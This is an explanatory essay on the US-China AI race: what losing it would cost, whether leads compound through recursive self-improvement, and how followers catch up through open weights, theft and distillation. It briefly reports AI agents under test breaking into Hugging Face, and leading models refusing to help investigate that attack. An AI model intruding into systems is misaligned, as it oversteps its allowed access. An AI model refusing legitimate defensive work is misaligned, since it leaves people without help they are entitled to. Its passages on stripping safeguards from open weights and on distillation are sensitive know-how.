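# How costly losing the AI race would be for a state

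## What it means for a state to lose the AI race

The AI race is the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Private companies do most of the building, while governments fund research, buy AI systems, and limit chip exports. American officials describe coming second as catastrophic. Other observers think that having the best model matters much less than this suggests, and that the country that uses AI most widely will benefit most. Some of this disagreement is about the technology, but much of it arises because people use the word "lose" for different events.

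A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than people at practically all of it. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal notes that many leaders of the top laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could be three to five years away.

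A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) private and rent out access, or it can publish them. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, without anyone's permission. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) gives an example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that stores and distributes AI models. Hugging Face's security team asked the leading American models to help reconstruct the attack, but they refused, apparently because their training against assisting intrusions also stopped them from investigating one. So the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

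Diffusion is the spread of a technology to other states and through each state's economy and armed forces. The weights of an open model can diffuse about as fast as a file downloads, but building the factories, training the engineers and forming the army units that would use them takes longer.

In late 2026 the United States leads the AI race and China is second. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, finds that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, though other estimates of the lag range from two to nine months. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which makes the models popular worldwide but hard to make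 money from.

### Three outcomes under one word

In its mildest sense, losing the AI race means reaching a given level of capability later than the leader. If the leader reaches it in March and the follower in September, the loss is whatever the leader did in those six months that the follower cannot undo, which could be very little or a lot. *America is still beating China in the AI race*, a post in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, imagines China with a lead big enough to hack into American banks and brokerage accounts and erase people's wealth. Hacking back would fail because the better Chinese AI would also be defending China, and a threat to launch nuclear weapons over empty brokerage accounts would hardly be believable. The scenario assumes a large and sustained lead, however, and is presented as something that might happen if AI turns out to help attackers more than defenders. If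 AI instead finds and patches security holes before anyone uses them, cyberwarfare would matter less than it does now.

Losing could also leave a state permanently poorer and weaker. It would keep its government, borders and weapons, but its companies would buy from the leader's companies, and it would negotiate from a worse position on everything. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described a similar kind of loss when he defined winning as 80 percent of the world using American technology, and losing as 80 percent using China's. Kahl and Mitre quote his definition in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, where they use it to describe one of the five races they think the United States and China are in. The definition fits poorly with talk of national survival, because most rich countries have stayed rich despite losing most technology races by market share.

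Then there is subjugation. The leader dictates the loser's policies or replaces its government, and the loser has no means of refusing.

Evidence for one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others. China has been months behind the United States throughout the current contest, but it has not fallen under anyone's rule, and according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, it has continuously narrowed the gap despite American restrictions. So people who think second place is fatal must be imagining a bigger lead than the present one, or a different kind of AI. Several of them say so, and make a stronger argument than their slogans suggest.

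### The runner-up and everyone else

China is the runner-up today, and the United States would be if China overtook it. Both have their own frontier developers, a huge economy and nuclear weapons, which may limit what the leading state could force on the runner-up. Nearly every other state has no frontier developer.

Those states never had a chance of coming first. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, a Hudson Institute commentary, Tugendhat argues that a state is sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, operate, secure and deploy foundational systems itself, and that access to someone else's does not count. He thinks two nations dominate by this standard. If his standard is right, the other states have already lost and can only settle whose systems they will depend on and on what terms. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, adds that they may have less say over the rules, since decisions made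 in Washington and Beijing could end up governing AI everywhere.

Open-weight models slightly reduce this dependence. A government that could never train a frontier model can run one on its own hardware, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. But the government still depends on a foreign company choosing to publish the next model.

A small state can also be worse off because a large state lost the race. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and NDTV reports that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. Egypt gains from this rivalry between China and the United States. If either dropped out of contention, Egypt would have only one of them to choose from.

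### "No day after tomorrow"

"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the AI race at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that if China were "to pull away from us on AI", nothing else would matter, including the American defence budget. He had been saying similar things since at least April, when he put the American lead at three to six months and said that failing to win in AI would mean "game over", according to the Miami Herald article *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*.

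The September remark is conditional on a state pulling away, which means much more than being a few months ahead. Bessent did not explain how a short lead would turn into one that large.

Chris Brose, president of Anduril, an American company that builds autonomous weapons, says there is such a thing as "losing a lead that is never recoverable". Thiessen (2026) quotes him from a podcast in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column of 17 September, which compares the AI race with the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, Thiessen writes, the United States could have closed the gap by building missiles faster. AI is different because better AI helps to build better AI, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The leading state therefore improves faster, while the state behind works with tools a generation older.

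Brose's argument rests on a mechanism that one can check, but it addresses only whether a loss would be permanent. A follower that never catches up suffers the first kind of loss indefinitely, and probably some of the second. The mechanism doesn't show whether the leader can give the follower orders.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, mostly argues for slowing down. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it has begun to help build its successors, and he wants companies to take more time over safety. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and he wants that lead "as large as possible". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Amodei says projects tied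 to the Chinese Communist Party would risk losing control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they would be able "to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)".

Kumari, citing Reuters, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The fear of losing the race also exists in China. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said in a speech that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

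Such remarks have consequences even if they are wrong. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a columnist for The New Indian Express discusses them alongside a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model includes the size of the winner's advantage. Saying "Whoever wins AI wins" amounts to assuming the maximum advantage, which leaves the narrowest range of situations in which an agreement to hold back is rational.

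### "Lead in what?"

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued the opposite in April 2026, describing AI as a continuous technology "with no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". Rivals copy one another's advances within months. The economic gains go to the country that first spreads AI through its industries, and China looks strong there. It accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and sells AI that is good enough at a much lower price. Adoption matters for armed forces too. They need models that have been tested, certified and built into working systems, and the American military can take more than a year to certify one.

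A technology can improve continuously, with no sudden jump or fixed end point, and still leave followers far behind if it improves quickly enough and the leader improves fastest. Copying the leader would keep followers close, so the argument that the gap will stay small depends heavily on it.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs enough military and economic capability to deter an attack. But he thinks Amodei's argument skips steps. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing or energy without leading in all of them, so anyone who claims that a lead brings domination needs to explain what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. The advantage also has to work outside a test, at scale, against an opponent who is trying to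 counter it. One such advantage, Bauschard says, would be Chinese systems that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

He also points out a tension in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the Chinese state would control the same AI. Amodei partly answers this by saying that China would face the risk of losing control first and would dominate only if it survived that risk. Still, if the risk is as high as Amodei fears, much of the danger from a Chinese lead would also threaten China.

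Bauschard shows that the case is incomplete, but not that it can't be completed. His own cyber example suggests what a complete version might look like.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest form of winning is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead, in technology and otherwise, big enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing usually use softer phrases. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats all of these as the same idea. They are not quite the same, since a state can be militarily superior for decades and dominate only some of the world.

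The more useful part of the post separates claims that usually travel together:

- The *theoretical* thesis is that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- The *practical* thesis is that the United States can get such a technology in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
- The *beneficial hegemony* thesis is that it would be good for the United States to get there first, other things being equal.

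Someone can accept the theoretical thesis without accepting the others. Even all the theses together do not show that racing is wise, because rivals react, perhaps by starting their own programme or launching a pre-emptive strike. Mateusz therefore adds a further thesis, that racing remains America's best bet even after accounting for such reactions.

Mateusz challenges the practical thesis by pointing out that being much more powerful is often not enough to get one's way. The United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. But the islanders' example is weak reassurance for a state that has lost a race, because they have nothing that outsiders badly want, as Mateusz partly concedes, and outsiders do not wish to kill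 them. Mateusz asks whether a leader could impose its values at an "acceptable moral cost". That is the right question about a scrupulous leader, but a losing state also has to consider that the leader may be unscrupulous.

The third thesis also looks different to states that are behind. Even if American dominance would be good for Americans, that would not reassure Beijing. An American ally with no frontier developer might welcome American dominance or dread it, depending on what it expected Washington to do.

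### Who has been telling the story

Companies that profit from the idea of a race have worked hard to spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the effort to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. Scale received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Palantir, whose chief executive says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Brose sells weapons, and Aschenbrenner,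 after publishing an essay saying that the free world's survival was at stake, started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Transformer accepts that some of these people are sincere. It also discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for work at two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI, so the funding is not all on one side of the debate.

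All this is a good reason to ignore how often the claim is repeated. A drone company would warn about losing to China whether or not the danger were real, so its warning is weak evidence either way. The Biden administration used the race to justify restricting chip exports and the Trump administration used it to justify deregulation, but neither use bears on whether a lead in AI compounds. Transformer also points to evidence that the race story is wrong about China's priorities. That evidence bears on whether China is racing, but a state can lose badly even to a rival that was barely trying.

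### Two questions that organise the dispute

What would bear on it is the answer to a pair of questions about the technology. J. Sullivan and T. Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in January and the site Kritik Bakış reprinted, argue that every confident AI policy hides assumptions about them. (They ask a third question, whether China is really racing for the frontier, which has more to do with how a follower behaves than with what losing would cost it.)

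AI might reach superintelligence, or it might develop what has been described as "bounded and jagged" intelligence. This second kind would be superb at mathematics or coding but poor at judgement or some physical work, and it would stay up against a limit for an extended period.

Followers can catch up easily if they can steal model weights, train well on older chips, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But catching up is hard if frontier capability depends on hardware, data, talent and institutional know-how that nobody can copy from a finished model.

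If AI reaches superintelligence and catching up is hard, the leader could gain lasting advantages of every kind. The extreme case is Brose's unrecoverable lead, which Sullivan and Feldman decline to take as their baseline. If AI reaches superintelligence but catching up is easy, the leader has a short window, which it might use to build its own defences or block everyone else. If AI stays bounded and catching up is hard, they expect a long, difficult contest over innovation, with stakes that are high but lower than with superintelligence. If AI stays bounded and catching up is easy, the contest is mostly about whose systems the rest of the world adopts, and The Cipher Brief's contributor is roughly right.

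A state would not strictly need a permanent lead to subjugate a rival. Six months would be enough if a superintelligence could do something in that time that the rival could neither survive nor reverse. AI that speeds up AI research lengthens the lag for a follower that has to repeat the work, but much less for one that can copy the result.

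## Whether a lead in AI capability grows or shrinks

The unrecoverable lead that Brose fears depends on AI speeding up AI research. The leader's researchers use their newest model to write code, run experiments and look for more efficient ways to train, so the next model arrives sooner. The follower's researchers get the same help only once they have built an equivalent model, and by then the leader has a better one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says one danger of recursive self-improvement is that it would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

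The loop alone increases the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. A follower that starts six months later and takes the same steps with the same resources reaches every level six months after the leader, however fast the two are moving. As progress speeds up, more of it happens in those six months, so the difference between their systems on any given day grows.

If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lag is one and a half doublings, so the leader is 2.8 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every two months, the same lag makes the leader 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. In general, the ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. The table also includes lags of two and nine months, the ends of the range of current estimates for China.

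| Capability doubles every | Two-month lag | Six-month lag | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| four months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| two months | 2 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| one month | 4 times | 64 times | 512 times |

If the follower's lag stays the same and capability doubles at a steady rate, however fast, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. The ratio rises only while the doubling time is shrinking or the lag is lengthening. When capability doubles every four months, a leader six months ahead is 2.8 times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time falls to one month, the follower must cut its lag to six weeks to keep the ratio at 2.8.

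Intelligence has no obvious unit, so it is unclear what it means for one AI to be "64 times as capable" as another. Ord notes that recent economic models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, or how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. On that measure, a leader that is 64 times ahead gets 64 times as much AI labour out of each chip as its rival. The measure doesn't cover how much damage the leader could do to the rival with that labour.

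A follower with fewer chips takes each step of AI progress more slowly, so its lag grows unless it can skip steps by copying. In the models Ord describes, total AI labour is efficiency multiplied by computing power. The United States has 16 times China's computing power. If it were also 2.8 times as efficient, and both countries gave the same share of their chips to AI research, it would have about 45 times China's AI labour. It would not progress 45 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and competing companies split the American total.

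### Lag against the length of the takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the followers' lag behind the leader with the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the book, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The rate at which AI improves at any moment depends on the effort put into improving it, divided by how strongly the problem resists that effort.

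Suppose the runner-up is three months behind. If the takeoff lasts three days, the leader has superintelligence before the runner-up's takeoff begins, and may be able to prevent it. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the runner-up goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, add that in a slow takeoff the first developers would probably license copies of their AI while competitors had time to bring their own up to standard.

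The lag between the first state and the second has varied a lot in past races. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, while the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Either lag would be trivial in a slow AI takeoff and enormous in a fast one. A moderate takeoff would last about as long as the lag, so the outcome would depend on the details of the case.

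Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends partly on how long a follower takes to change course after it sees what the leader is doing. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) restates Bostrom's point that switching to a better approach can require new equipment and a new architecture, and may be no quicker than starting again. Wu objects that a follower with a promising approach of its own may not need to switch. Wu also argues that building something that can resist the leader usually takes less time than building something that can dominate everyone. This seems right for many weapons, but it assumes that the follower knows what it will have to resist.

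In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could gain a decisive lead even if AI develops gradually. He granted that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, rather than a sudden jump, but still put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

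He starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He concludes that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. No country ever got thirty years ahead, but if everything moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth what a thirty-year lead was, and if it moves 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

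Kokotajlo argues that one project could get that far ahead, even when the rest of the world combined discovers much more than it does, because it can keep its discoveries to itself. In his model, each project either publishes an advance for everyone to use or hoards it for its own use. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has more to work with than any other, even if most of the world's advances happen elsewhere. This makes it faster, and its hoard grows.

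Leaks would shrink a lead, but Kokotajlo expects research to speed up far more than spying, since the people and institutions that leak would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thinks an entire economy leaks much more than an AI project. Followers could also pool their research to catch up with the leader, but he doubts that they would manage it, because AI progress depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face.

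The weakest part of the argument is the conversion from years to months. A six-month lag, roughly China's at present, would equal thirty years in his sense only if technological change ran sixty times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. His own scenario treats a six-month lead as worth 15 to 150 years, which requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, well beyond the range he began with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of them thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the speed, a six-month lead is worth five years. A country five years behind in military technology is in trouble, but countries in that position have often defended themselves.

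Kokotajlo later accepted a more basic objection, that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has private discoveries that would take the follower six months to match. Then research everywhere speeds up tenfold, mostly because of discoveries both can use. The leader still has the same number of private discoveries, but the follower can now match them in under three weeks. So if most progress is public, a general speed-up shortens the follower's lag.

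Whether a lead grows therefore depends a great deal on how much of the leader's progress happens in private. Grace observes that in Bostrom's scenario, until the leading AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from outside, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After that, the leader can keep the gains. The exchange between today's leader and follower is already lopsided in the way Kokotajlo described, since OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike most of their Chinese rivals, keep the weights of their best models private.

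### What would stop the gap from widening

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate on its own. They consider what happens when AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. If new improvements then arrive more than 1 percent faster, progress accelerates. If they arrive exactly 1 percent faster, growth is exponential, and if the speedup is smaller, growth gradually dies out.

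Progress accelerates when *s* + *r* × *c* is greater than 1. Here *s* is the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones, *c* is the percentage gain in AI capability from a 1 percent improvement in algorithms, and *r* is the percentage gain in the pace of discovery from a 1 percent gain in AI capability. Economists find that *s* is well below 1 in ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, because the easy discoveries come first, so AI's contribution, *r* × *c*, has to make up the difference for progress to accelerate.

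If a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, the gap in capability grows when the total is above 1, stays the same when it is exactly 1, and shrinks towards zero when it is below 1. It shrinks because the leader's last six months of work add less and less to what it already had.

Fast progress doesn't show whether AI improvements are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" for AI research, which is above 1 if each improvement leads to more improvement in the next development cycle, and below 1 if the effect fades. More productive research speeds up progress without necessarily changing that number. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. If developers share their improvements, the field as a whole can pass 1 even when no developer could do so alone, but the resulting acceleration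 then gives no developer a private advantage.

A shortage of chips might stop AI from accelerating AI research, but that wouldn't necessarily help the follower. Testing new ideas takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. AI that produces ideas faster than developers can test them doesn't speed up research much, and the follower, with fewer chips, would reach this limit first. It may also gain less from the same ideas. By one estimate, algorithms for the first stage of training improve about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

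Money can ease the shortage, and the leader has an advantage there too, because better models bring in revenue to buy more chips. But the leader also has problems, such as the local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A ceiling on improvement would help the follower much more. If a piece of software already gets half of what is physically possible out of a chip, research can at most double its performance. Progress also stalls if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose that training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost halves, then stays there until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The leader goes through it first, the follower does the same six months later, and the gap closes again. Closing the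 gap could take a long time, however. Ord thinks growth will level off, but possibly many orders of magnitude above where it started, and the leader would have months to use its more capable AI before the follower caught up.

Ord also points to how long the loop takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. In a common model, capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, and if that power is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. No follower could keep up with that, however short its lag. Ord shows that such growth is impossible unless the time per generation falls towards zero. Milder growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity would still widen the gap. A follower six months behind is two generations back if each generation takes three months, and thirteen back if each takes two weeks. Ord expects the faster-than-exponential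 phase to end once developers can't make the generations any shorter.

The lead could also widen only in some subjects. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in messier work. A leader might then be far ahead in programming but only slightly ahead in most of what an economy or an army needs.

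### Whether the loop is running in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress sustains its own acceleration if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The index combines many benchmark results into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so their condition would be met if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

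Each one-point rise in a model's score has probably increased engineers' productivity by less than 15 percent on average. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded, while 15 percent a point would have produced roughly a tenfold gain.

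Even the 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point. But an average since early 2025 hides any recent rise, and the latest points probably brought larger gains than the first ones. The threshold is uncertain too, because the estimate of how much progress each unit of research effort produces rests largely on data from 2024 and earlier. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. Two of them add in an informal METR note, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out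 a long and rapid acceleration.

The more dramatic evidence comes from the companies:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of choices made during AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.
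- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents went from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

OpenAI's figures measure how much AI its researchers use, and a researcher who spends $600 a day on agents might be getting a great deal out of them or very little. Lines of code are a bit closer to a measure of output, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The research comparison is the most relevant of these, but Anthropic was evaluating its own model. Some outside measurements point the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work on tasks that last at least 16 hours,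 near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. It also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research from the code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score. However, reproducing a known result is much easier than finding a new one.

Anthropic has also found a bottleneck in human code review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* both report that people can't review the code fast enough, though their headlines give different shares. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If review took a fifth of the time and AI made everything else instantaneous, the work would go only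 five times as fast. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because it has seen no flattening in the curves so far. That is weak evidence, since a curve that will eventually level off can look exponential for most of the way up.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

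Even if all the companies' figures are right, they show only that the frontier is speeding up. Chinese researchers can use coding agents too, and may be speeding up just as much. Cunningham and colleagues don't include a follower in their equations, though they do warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

Direct comparisons are scarcer and older. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a website where people vote on which of two AI answers they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and the best model from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had 1,449. That gap means people would pick Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. But votes on chatbot answers are a poor guide to which model is better at AI research. The report also puts the best closed model 3.3 percent ahead of the best open-weight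 one, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. This is a small move in the leader's favour, but it compares ways of releasing models, not countries. Both comparisons predate the summer of 2026, when, according to Amodei, progress became drastically faster.

Newer estimates of China's lag in months would help, but they could also mislead. If the lag stayed at six months while the doubling time fell from four months to two, China would appear to be keeping pace even as the American lead in capability grew from 2.8 times to 8 times.

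## How followers catch up

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. China has stayed that close even though American companies have far more chips and keep the weights of their best models private.

The legal scholar Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that leads in AI don't last, because AI is software and spreads quickly. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for such a temporary advantage.

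No single advance stays exclusive for long. Chinese companies matched the best American models of 2024 long ago, but American companies have since built better ones and are still ahead. A gap of a few percent can also correspond to a lag of months. For example, Stanford HAI's index put closed models only 3.3 percent ahead of open-weight ones, while Epoch's put them about four months ahead.

How close a follower can stay depends on what it can copy and how long the copying takes.

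### Getting hold of the model

Downloading an open-weight model is the fastest way to catch up. The follower gets all the model's capabilities and can adapt it or remove its safeguards, and the developer can never take it back. But the follower doesn't learn from the weights how the developer trained the model, and it still needs chips to run the model and people to build the next one.

Open weights do little to help China catch up with the United States, because most of the good open models are Chinese. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the American company Meta used to make almost all the open models people talked about, but that in the year to February 2026 they all came from China. American companies publish some weights, but not those of their best models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scores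 nine points higher in Epoch AI's data.

States with no frontier developer gain most. They may not need a large data centre if they can wait. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

These releases could stop. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how companies switch between open and closed models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta has since moved towards closed models. Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu, also Chinese, went from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. If the Chinese companies closed their models, a foreign government that relied on them would keep the ones it had already downloaded but fall further behind every month, while China itself would lose much less.

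Stealing a closed model's weights would have the same effect as downloading an open model, except that the thief wouldn't have to wait for a release. Even the biggest open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, would fit on a single hard drive. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

A stolen model goes out of date as fast as any other, so a follower that relied on theft would have to keep stealing. Stolen methods, such as training code and experimental results, take longer to use because the thief still has to train a model, but they also help the thief build the next one.

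### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation requires nothing more than a customer account. The follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. (Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model gives to each possible next word, which customers usually can't see in full, but people now use the term for training on answers too.)

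*Keeping up with the GPTs* looks at how well smaller models can learn from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. A model with 32 billion parameters came close to R1's scores after training on its answers, but one with 1.5 billion fell far short. On problems from a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the larger of the two 72.6 percent and the smaller 28.9 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8 percent, respectively.

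Distillation doesn't take much data either. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Google has made similar complaints. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to work out what makes it so capable. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, that would be about 100 million tokens, a fortieth of what it takes to distil R1.

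These are accusations by companies against their competitors, and they don't settle how much the distillation helped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a detailed analysis, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) thinks that distillation must account for some of China's progress but that nobody outside the companies knows how much. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad capabilities with several times less computing power. That would help a lot, but probably not enough to close the gap in 2025, when Chinese companies had roughly a tenth of the computing power of the leading American ones. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate rests on a few loosely comparable cases.

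Some abilities are hard to learn from another model's answers alone. Learning to reason through many kinds of problems generally takes a lot of practice by trial and error, which the follower has to set up and pay for itself. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts.

A model trained by distillation also can't learn from answers that the original model refuses to give. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat every other open-weight model but was far behind the best American models, and suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible, given the refusals that Hugging Face's security team ran into.

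### Repeating the research

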